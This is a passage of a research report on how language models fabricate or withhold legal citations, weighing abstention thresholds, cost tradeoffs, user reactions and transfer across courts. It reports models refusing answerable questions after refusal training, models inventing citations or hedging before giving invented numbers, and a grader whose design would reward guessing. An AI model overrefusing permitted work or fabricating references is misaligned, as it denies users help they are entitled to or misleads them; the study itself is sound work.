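To prevent this, a system could record, for each claim, both the text it read and the text the claim is about. If they differ, the answer should name both and link to the one the system read. In this example, the answer would report the law firm's view that the decision makes joint trials risky, link to the note, and give 995 F.2d 346 as the citation printed there. The system should also not put quotation marks around anything it found only in paraphrase.

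### Research agents and exact references

Research agents, which run many searches before writing a report, could solve the problem by searching until they find the opinion. The 2026 evidence, which comes from outside law, suggests that these agents also need a separate check on their references.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links in answers from ten systems. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their links. The rate was 10.7% for two research agents combined and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search.

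That comparison may make research agents in general look worse than they are. Google's agent, which supplied most of the links in the combined figure, invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. Some of the links counted as invented may also have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

Giving the models a link-checking tool cut the share of links that didn't work from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool also couldn't classify about a fifth of Claude's links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visits, both common in legal databases. A working link may still lead to a law-firm note instead of the opinion.

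Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested a task closer to the *Malcolm* request. They gave three models with web search the title and author of a scientific paper and asked for its full bibliographic entry, including the volume and pages. Across 931 papers, the models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct.

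Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search. That probably explains part of the gap, but search engines may also have indexed fewer of the newest papers. Models would face both problems with newly decided cases.

For a legal developer, the most useful result is that the share of completely correct entries rose to 78.3% when the researchers retrieved each paper's official record with ordinary software and had the model revise its entry to match. Doing the search and the revision as separate steps introduced new errors at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.8% for combining them.

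More than a fifth of the entries still contained an error after the model had seen the official record. For a case citation, the software could copy the number from the court database into the answer, so the model never has to write the digits. If the database has no record of *Malcolm*, the software would leave the number blank, and the model could still give the partial citation and the description from the treatise, and suggest where the user might find the opinion.

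## What caution costs the user

When a model withholds the *Malcolm* citation, the user loses only a guess if the model never learned the number, but has to do an unnecessary search if the model would have got it right. Making a model more cautious usually produces some of both, so a developer has to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid one fabrication. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* provides the most detailed legal evidence on this tradeoff, although its models choose a holding instead of recalling a citation.

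### Removing the right holding

In CaseHOLD, a model chooses which of five holdings a court attributed to a cited case. Demir added a sixth option for when none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions (31%), Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

In one of these questions, a court cites *In re Bernal* while declining to create a remedy that only looks fairer in hindsight. All six text-generating models picked the replacement holding, which is about claims and remedies raised too late.

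Demir also tested four *decision models*. Developers build these on language models, but they return a probability for each option instead of text. The first of them, Jev, came out in September 2026. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Output | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Probabilities | 30.1% | 26.2% |
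| d1-ultra | Probabilities | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Probabilities | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it paid heavily for them. Per 100 questions, it made about two fewer wrong picks than Gemini and rejected the right holding about 15 more times. (Some of those 15 may not be lost answers, because Jev might have chosen a wrong holding if it had been forced to pick one.)

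### Moving the threshold

The developer can adjust how cautious a decision model is by changing the threshold at which the system abstains. The model gives "none" a probability, and the system abstains whenever that probability exceeds the threshold. A lower threshold makes the system abstain on more questions with no right holding, but also reject more right holdings. The developer can plot the two rates against each other for every threshold and pick a point on the resulting curve.

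With its ordinary answers, pplx-decider identified 43.5% of the questions that had no correct holding. Applying a threshold increased this to 57.7% but also raised false abstentions from 1.8% to 4.2%. Per 100 questions, that means four or five fewer wrong picks and one or two more false abstentions, a tradeoff most lawyers would probably accept.

Gemini did slightly better at the same false-abstention rate, recognising 62.2%, but it has only that one setting. A developer could ask a text-generating model to state its confidence and have it abstain below a threshold. Demir tried this with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions. When the model picked a holding although none was right, its average stated confidence was 91%. Abstaining below 90% still removed many of the wrong picks, but a developer needs questions with known answers to find a useful threshold.

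### Asking a second model

Demir also combined models in an *agreement gate*. The system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option, and sends every other question to a person. The second model is so cheap that it adds only about 1% to the cost. Demir measured the effect on 3,720 questions that had played no part in setting any thresholds:

| Per 100 questions | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews |
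|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemini with the gate | 9.4 | 12.7 |

A wrong citation here means any wrong holding, whether or not the right one was on the list. An unnecessary review is a question that went to a person even though the right holding was on the list.

The second column understates the lawyer's work. Demir counts a flagged question as a correct result when no holding was right, but somebody still has to find the missing authority. About 31 questions in 100 had no right holding, and the gate let a wrong holding through on at most 9.4 of those. So the lawyer got no holding on at least 34 questions in 100, compared with about 22 for Gemini alone.

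Demir did not test the gate on identifiers, but it might work better for them than for a choice among six options, where two models will sometimes agree by luck. If two models each write 995 F.2d 346 from memory, they have almost certainly both learned it, or both learned the same misprint. But the gate would withhold every number that only one of them knows.

### Putting a price on the two errors

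Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir writes this as

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. It plays the same role as the penalty in the reward rule described earlier, where a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a k of 9. Demir's rates give these costs per 100 questions:

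| k | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate | A tool that never gives a holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 69 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 | 69 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 | 69 |

The gate is slightly worse at k = 1 but better once k passes about 1.1. For comparison, the last column shows a tool that never answers. It makes no wrong citations, but it causes an unnecessary review for each of the 69 questions that have a right holding. Once k passes about 6, even the gated system does worse than this tool. Demir found something similar with other settings. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

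The result therefore depends almost entirely on the value of k. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and describes the values 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

The cost of a false citation relative to that of an unnecessary lookup, k, could vary widely with how well a lawyer checks citations. Suppose, for illustration, that an unnecessary lookup takes $20 of a lawyer's time and a false citation that reaches a court costs $10,000 in fines, fees and lost business. If the lawyer misses one false citation in 100, each false citation costs about $120 on average ($100 for the risk that it reaches a court and $20 for the lookup that usually exposes it), so k is 6. If the lawyer misses one in 1,000, k is 1.5. Lawyers who check least therefore most need a cautious tool, but they may also be the least patient with it.

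The burden on the user also depends on how often the right authority is missing. Demir set this at 31%, and the true share in legal research is unknown. If it were 5%, the gate would trigger about 17.6 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and it would have fewer wrong picks to prevent.

These figures also do not carry over directly to the *Malcolm* request, because they come from a single multiple-choice task on US case law in English. A false reporter citation is easier to detect than a wrong holding, because one lookup is usually enough. A withheld citation is also easier to replace than a withheld holding if the model still gives the case name, court and year. Both errors therefore do less harm for identifiers than for holdings, so k could be higher or lower.

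### Training moves the balance

Demir's two trained copies of Qwen3-8B, described earlier, show how much the choice of training targets affects caution. Each copy learned from 10,000 questions.

| Version | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% |

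The untrained model in the first row looks cautious only because it chose "none" for most of both kinds of question. The copy trained on Jev's probabilities had almost the same balance of false abstentions and wrong picks as Jev. Training on the correct answers removed most of the false abstentions but also produced the most wrong picks.

The copy trained on correct answers beats the untrained model under the cost formula unless k is above about 10. Even then, a developer would probably do better to keep the trained copy and make it abstain more readily, because it was much better than the untrained model at telling questions with a right holding from those without one (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.658). Demir trained each copy only once, so small differences between them could be chance.

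Training a model to abstain tends to make it abstain too often. Cheng and colleagues' supervised model, for instance, falsely abstained on 19.2% of its trivia questions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that a prompt can have a similar effect. Its test, built from the video game *Minecraft*, has 300 unanswerable questions about features that appeared after the cut-off date of the documents the models could search, and 700 answerable questions about older features.

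The models declined many of the answerable questions when given a prompt from another benchmark, RefusalBench, with instructions to answer only from the supplied documents. Failed searches may explain some of these refusals, since the usual search missed the right passage for 9% of the answerable questions and the prompt discouraged the models from answering from memory.

Teaching a model to refuse may make it less helpful even when it does answer. *Recognizing Limits* (2024) reports that teaching refusal lowered models' win rate in comparisons of general helpfulness. The drop was nearly 2% for two of the training methods with 3-billion-parameter models, and over 10% for every method with 7-billion-parameter models.

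False abstention isn't inevitable. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports on two methods of training models that answer questions about images. The methods raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95% in one test condition, with no false refusals detected on a set of harmless control questions. However, some refusals also included an answer, which for a citation would mean a disclaimer followed by an invented number. It is probably also easier for a model to notice that a picture lacks the evidence than to notice that a number is missing from memory.

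Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If both models were able to answer the same number of questions correctly, caution would have prevented two right answers and 49 wrong ones per 100 questions. That would be an excellent trade-off at any plausible k. But they are different models, and the newer one may have been able to answer more questions correctly than it did.

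### How people react to a refusal

Users don't necessarily think they are better off when a model declines to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, with answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Some answers were correct and some were false. Depending on their group, participants also saw zero, two or four refusals.

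People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, a bare refusal scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals but made no significant difference when there were four.

Refusing also did not increase people's trust in the system, because they rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. However, the groups gave the system about the same overall rating, except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so guessing is most dangerous for them.

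These participants had nothing to lose from a false answer, so a lawyer facing a $5,000 penalty might rank the answers differently. The refusals also lacked the partial citation or search advice that a legal tool could add. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied refusals made for safety reasons and found that users disliked direct refusals most and partial help least, which suggests that users would prefer a partial citation to "I don't know".

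Professionals using a research tool for their own work were more forgiving. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on a system that answers policy questions from World Bank reports and abstains when the evidence is thin. Most of the 20 users interviewed welcomed this, and one called "I don't know" half of the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Two saw it as a limitation, and one of them said they would turn to Google after repeated refusals. Several wanted help rewording the question or a pointer to another source. The interviewees were probably more satisfied than typical users, since they had answered the survey and agreed to talk.

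AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, and under 10% once it held more than 4,000. For a legal tool, adding judgments to the collection may therefore reduce unnecessary refusals more than any change to the threshold.

### Lawyers, litigants and providers

The case for caution is strongest when the user is a lawyer with a subscription to a legal database. The lawyer can find *Malcolm* by name in a minute or two and has to open the opinion anyway before relying on it, so withholding the citation number adds very little work.

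People without a lawyer or a paid database are in a harder position, and more of them are appearing in court. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the share of US federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, was around 11% for years and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) mentions a litigant who explained his faulty citations by saying that he had no access to specialised legal resources. If a tool often declines to give him a citation, he may have no authority to cite at all.

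Self-represented litigants' lack of resources also makes a fabricated citation harder for them to catch. They account for 81% of the 295 Australian cases of problematic AI use described in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. That figure isn't their error rate, because it leaves out everyone who used AI without trouble. Still, withholding a real citation and fabricating one both harm these users more than they harm a lawyer, so a tool for the public shouldn't necessarily guess more freely.

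Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* reports that Graciela Dela Torre, who represented herself against an insurance company, cited "Carr v. Gateway" as a 2013 federal decision in a dispute over employee benefits. The insurer called the case a hallucination. A case of that name exists, but it was a consumer class action that the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011. If her AI tool had given her only the name and the correct court, she could have found the opinion in a free database and seen that it concerned a different kind of dispute.

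Her opponent also had to look up the citation, and k leaves out that work if the user alone sets it. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge says that unrepresented litigants who used to file one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. Judges and opponents have to check those papers, whatever the filer thinks of the tool. Bloomberg Law also reports that New York judges have not imposed big fines on non-lawyers for fake citations. That seems fair to people who don't know better, but it means the user bears even less of the burden.

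Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose the level of caution. In practice, the provider of a general chatbot chooses a default for everyone and has a commercial reason to set it low. A user who gets a refusal may try a competitor that answers, and won't discover until later, if ever, that the answer was false.

It is unclear how many users would leave. The overall ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggest that people tolerate a refusal rate of 11% to 22%, but participants couldn't switch to another tool. Nearly three-quarters of AVA's users came for only one session, though the study doesn't show whether abstentions were the reason.

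Providers could also make their models less cautious without meaning to. Many train their models on users' ratings of individual answers, and Nahar and colleagues warn that such ratings can reward a false answer over an honest refusal. To keep its model from inventing citations, a provider would have to check the identifiers in rated answers before using the ratings, so that training doesn't reward the model for citing a case that doesn't exist.

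## Whether caution carries over between areas of law

A developer would probably tune a citation tool on cases that are easy to check, such as Supreme Court judgments. Users would then also ask it about trial-court rulings, foreign statutes and other sources. Whether the tool remains as cautious on these depends on how the model ranks citations, its threshold for withholding them and its tendency to decline.

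The *ranking* is how reliably the model gives higher confidence to citations it has learned than to those it guesses. The *threshold* is the confidence at which it starts giving the citation number. The *habit* is whether it withholds the number when its confidence is low. Any one of these can fail in a new area of law while the other two still work.

### The same ranking with a different result

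Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 Supreme Court cases and 1,000 trial-court cases, and makes it answer every question. It gets 800 of the Supreme Court citations right, but only 100 of the trial-court ones. (These figures are made up.)

| Confidence | Supreme Court, right | Supreme Court, wrong | Trial courts, right | Trial courts, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 400 | 2 | 50 | 9 |
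| High | 320 | 18 | 40 | 81 |
| Low | 80 | 180 | 10 | 810 |

For both kinds of court, half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones have very high confidence. Confidence therefore ranks right answers above wrong ones equally well for both, with an AUROC of 0.92.

The developer looks only at the Supreme Court results and decides that the model should give a citation when its confidence is high or very high. For the Supreme Court cases, 720 of the 740 citations the model gives (97%) are right. Under the same rule, 90 of the 180 trial-court citations it gives are fabricated.

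The reason is that the threshold multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount:

odds among given answers = odds among all answers × (share of right answers given / share of wrong answers given)

Here the threshold lets through 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of an answer being right by 9. Those odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1 for the Supreme Court and from 1:9 to 1:1 for the trial courts.

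Raising the threshold to "very high" helps, but still only 50 of the 59 trial-court citations (85%) would be right, and the model would withhold 40 more citations that it knows. A well-calibrated model wouldn't have this problem, because its confidence would be lower for cases it knows less well.

### Four models and 15,000 case names

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked almost exactly the *Malcolm* question in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 published cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts, gave four models the name of each case, and asked for its citation. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. All four are now obsolete, so the error rates are only of historical interest, but the comparison between courts is still useful.

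The models were also asked other factual questions about the same cases, such as who wrote the opinion. Across these questions, they did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, which hold trials. Among the appeals courts, they did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and worst on the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential.

On Supreme Court cases, three of the four models did much better on the most prominent tenth, with prominence measured by how central a case is in the citation network. The models made the most errors on the oldest and newest cases and the fewest on those from the 1950s and 1960s.

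The results below show how abstention on the citation question varied by court. The share of right answers is what remains after subtracting the fabrications and abstentions that Dahl and colleagues report.

| Model | Court | Right | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Supreme Court | 28.4% | 62.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4 | Appeals courts | 2.0% | 72.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4 | District courts | 0.4% | 61.0% | 38.6% |
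| GPT-3.5 | Supreme Court | 27.5% | 68.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Appeals courts | 5.1% | 75.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | District courts | 0.3% | 70.2% | 29.5% |

PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never declined to answer at any court level. They got fewer than 10% of the Supreme Court citations right and almost none of the others.

GPT-4's rate of right answers was 28 points lower on the bottom courts than on the top court, and its abstention rate was 29 points higher, so it fabricated about as often on both. On the appeals courts, its rate of right answers was 26 points lower than on the top court but its abstention rate was only 16 points higher, so it fabricated more often.

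Keeping pace is a low standard, though. A model that can correctly give fewer than one district-court citation in 100 should decline nearly every time, but GPT-4 declined less than two-fifths of the time. Of the citations it gave, 31% were right for the Supreme Court and under 1% for the district courts. The middle row would have applied to a *Malcolm* user with GPT-4, even though the Second Circuit was one of the better-known courts.

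How often the models declined depended as much on the prompt as on the court. The researchers told the models to give only the citation and "nothing else", which discourages them from admitting ignorance. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers added three example cases with their correct citations. With these examples, GPT-4 declined 72.9% of the district-court requests, nearly twice as many as before, while GPT-3.5 declined only 5.4%, down from 29.5%.

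With the examples, GPT-4 also fabricated citations least often for the courts where it was least accurate. It fabricated 27.0% of district-court citations and 68.9% of Supreme Court ones, but it got only 0.1% of the district-court citations right. Dahl and colleagues count an abstention as a success, so a reader who saw only the 27.0% could easily conclude that GPT-4 was accurate on district-court cases.

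### Caution about one fact and not another

The habit also failed to carry over between questions about the same cases. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 responded as follows for district-court cases:

| Request | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The citation of the case | 38.6% | 61.0% |
| A word-for-word quotation from it | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The citation of a precedent it relies on | 1.7% | 95.6% |
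| The court that decided it | 0.0% | 82.9% |

GPT-4 almost always refused to quote, perhaps because its training had discouraged it from reproducing text, but it almost never refused to name a precedent, even though its answers were wrong about 19 times in 20.

The last row is relevant to the partial citation recommended earlier, which includes the court. GPT-4 named the wrong district court for most cases, even though the prompt for that question included the correct citation. A treatise would usually name the court, so a model may name it more accurately for a case like *Malcolm*. But teaching a model to withhold numbers may not teach it to withhold a court it hasn't learned.

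### How well the ranking held

Dahl and colleagues did not measure whether the models ranked known citations above guesses. They did ask whether cases exist, using real cases and invented ones such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". Counting a "yes" as a high score and a "no" as a low one gives an AUROC for telling real cases from invented ones:

| Model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
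|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 did about equally well at every court level, while PaLM 2 became much worse below the Supreme Court and GPT-3.5 ended close to chance. So a ranking can still hold for less familiar courts, but it doesn't always.

Dahl and colleagues are more pessimistic about the first two models, which they say "simply prefer to deny the existence of any case". Llama 2 did deny every real case when the prompt contained examples, but the description doesn't fit the figures used here. GPT-4, for instance, accepted 76% to 83% of the real cases and at most 7% of the invented ones. A fairer objection is that invented names like SolarFlare may be easy to reject, and that the question supplies a citation instead of asking for one.

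Their calibration test also shows that a model can fail to use a signal that its answer is probably wrong. The researchers estimated confidence by asking each question ten more times and counting how often the first answer came back. For PaLM 2 on district-court citations, this confidence exceeded the share of right answers by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Practically none of its answers were right, so its confidence was also near zero, meaning the first answer almost never came back. PaLM 2 never declined to answer, although a rule requiring the repeated answers to agree with the first would have blocked nearly all of those fabrications.

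Across all the questions, the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.190. Rescaling its confidence using questions with known answers cut the gap to 0.033. Such rescaling corrects the threshold but doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't help GPT-3.5 tell real district-court cases from invented ones.

### A wrong number means something different in each system

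Identifiers also differ between areas of law in what a wrong guess looks like.

| Identifier | What a wrong guess usually is | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Article of a code | A real article on another subject | Reading the article |
| UK neutral citation | A real judgment of the same court and year | Comparing the names |
| Reporter volume and page | A page of another opinion | Comparing the names |
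| Westlaw number of an unreported decision | Another ruling, or nothing | Searching a paid database |

Checking whether an identifier exists is therefore nearly useless for codes. Ovcharov's larger database of Ukrainian court decisions contained 1,173 of the 1,177 different articles the models cited, whether or not those articles answered the question.

Whether software catches an invented reporter citation depends on how it looks up pages. Suppose a volume has 1,500 pages and 250 opinions. An invented page number then has a one-in-six chance of being the first page of an opinion. A tool that looks up only first pages would flag the other five-sixths. A tool that returns whichever opinion contains the page would find a real case almost every time, so it also has to compare the case names.

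Many trial-court rulings never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers cite them by docket number or by a number from a commercial database, and an open database may have no record of them. Dahl and colleagues sampled only cases from printed reporters, so their district-court results don't cover these rulings.

These differences affect the threshold too. Consider a rule that accepts a number if at least two of ten sampled answers match. If the model guesses at random, the chance of passing by luck is:

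- about 0.15% for a reporter citation with 30,000 possibilities
- about 37% for the 99 articles of the GDPR
- about 68% for the 43 articles of the Saudi data protection law

A rule that works for reporter citations would accept most random guesses about the Saudi law. Requiring six matching answers rejects nearly all random guesses in all three systems, but a model could still pass by repeating the same wrong article.

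Differences between citation systems can also distort training. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning with a grader that checks only whether an identifier exists. If the grader checks whether a case begins on the cited page, the model would often lose points for guessing at reporter citations, but it would never lose points for guessing at a GDPR article as long as the number was between 1 and 99. The model would learn to be cautious about cases and to guess at legislation, even though the grader seems to apply a single rule.

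### What happens outside law

The training experiments described earlier give some evidence of how well caution carries over. Cheng and colleagues' preference-trained model did better than their supervised one on the type of trivia used in training, but worse on questions from Google searches. A developer who compares training methods in only one area of law could choose the wrong method for another.

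Calibration carried over only in part. Damani and colleagues' model was less well calibrated on other datasets than on its main test, though still better than before training. He and colleagues' model guessed less than before on obscure facts, but its accuracy still fell far short of the stated threshold. These results suggest that a general habit of caution carries over better than the ability to meet a specific accuracy threshold. All of them concern general questions, so they are only indirect evidence about law.

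*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of transfer, between reasons for declining to answer. It covers 20 models and 20 datasets, which include questions with false premises, questions nobody can answer, and problems with essential details removed. Models recognised almost all of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. No model was consistently best, and larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

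Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made the models decline to answer more often in most situations. But when a question lacked essential details, the trained models declined less often than the base model did. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions. If so, a model that learns to reject invented cases may not learn to withhold the number of a real one.

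Two models did worse after being trained to reason, declining 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, including on maths and science. They often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't decline to answer it.

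None of the datasets in *AbstentionBench* is about law, and none isolates the *Malcolm* problem, where many people know the answer but the model hasn't learned it. The closest are questions about events after the model's training. A small model classified which answers counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### Current models on questions that include law

The closest benchmark for current models is AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 difficult questions in six areas, including law. Models answer closed-book and are instructed in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) say in *AA-Omniscience* that they avoided questions about page numbers and publication details, except where a field depends on exact text. Law questions can therefore require a particular section number, which must match exactly.

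The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A separate "hallucination rate" is more informative about the habit:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

An Artificial Analysis benchmark measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't get the question fully right. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a wrong-answer rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and 37 wrong, and declined or partly answered only six. The benchmark's results page, *All evaluations*, showed that a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate at the time, at 17%. A model that knows more facts isn't necessarily more willing to admit what it doesn't know.

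Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads a newer version of the test with a score of 54. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls it the model least likely to hallucinate, but the score alone can't establish that, because a model that gets 77% right and 23% wrong scores the same as one that gets 54% right and declines to answer the rest.

These figures cover all six areas together. At the benchmark's launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a model's reliability in one field is a poor guide to its reliability in another. But Jackson and colleagues scaled the published comparison separately within each area, so it doesn't show whether any model was more or less cautious in law than in medicine.

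The grader can also count a hedged answer as an abstention. One of its examples of declining is an answer that admits ignorance and then names two possible people. A reply such as "I'm not certain, but it may be 991 F.2d 512" could therefore count as an abstention, although it gives the user an invented number.

According to bb.lv, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often than its predecessor's in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This figure measures accuracy rather than how often the model declines to answer when it lacks a fact, so it also leaves open whether caution carries over between areas of law.

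### Testing transfer between legal fields

No published study seems to have trained a model to withhold citations in one area of law and then tested it in another. Alrajeh compared models on two data protection laws without training them to withhold citations, and they declined less reliably on the law they knew less well. Liao's models recalled articles of Taiwan's civil law less well than articles of its criminal law, but he allowed them to omit the article number only in the civil law tests.

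A proper experiment could use four fields: US appeals cases, US district-court cases, UK judgments with neutral citations, and articles of EU legislation. The researchers would train a copy of the model on three fields and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with a new copy until they had tested each field. They would compare each copy with the untrained model and with one trained on all four fields.

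The researchers would first need to find out which citations the model knows by asking for each identifier ten times. A random sample could contain too few known citations to be of much use. If the model knows 10 of 1,000 district-court citations and its true AUROC is 0.85, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points. With 300 known and 300 unknown citations, it is about 3 points. The researchers could then use the odds formula above to estimate how the model would do on the mix of cases users ask about.

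The test requests should be plain ones, with no instruction about declining. In a second run, the researchers would make the model answer everything and record its confidence. Comparing the two runs would show what went wrong and what to do about it:

| Result in the new field | What failed | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence no longer separates right from wrong | Ranking | Train on that field, or look up every number |
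| Confidence separates them, but too many given numbers are wrong | Threshold | Reset it using cases from that field |
| The model gives numbers despite low confidence | Habit | Add requests from that field to the training set |

Real cases would still leave it unclear what the model had read, so the researchers should repeat the test with invented judgments, as described earlier, and with invented statutes. They would also have to grade what the model says about each source, because in a new area of law a cautious model could simply refuse to answer and stop passing on what it learned from the commentary. The invented cases should have ordinary party names, so that the model can't tell they are invented, as it might with a name like SolarFlare Technologies.
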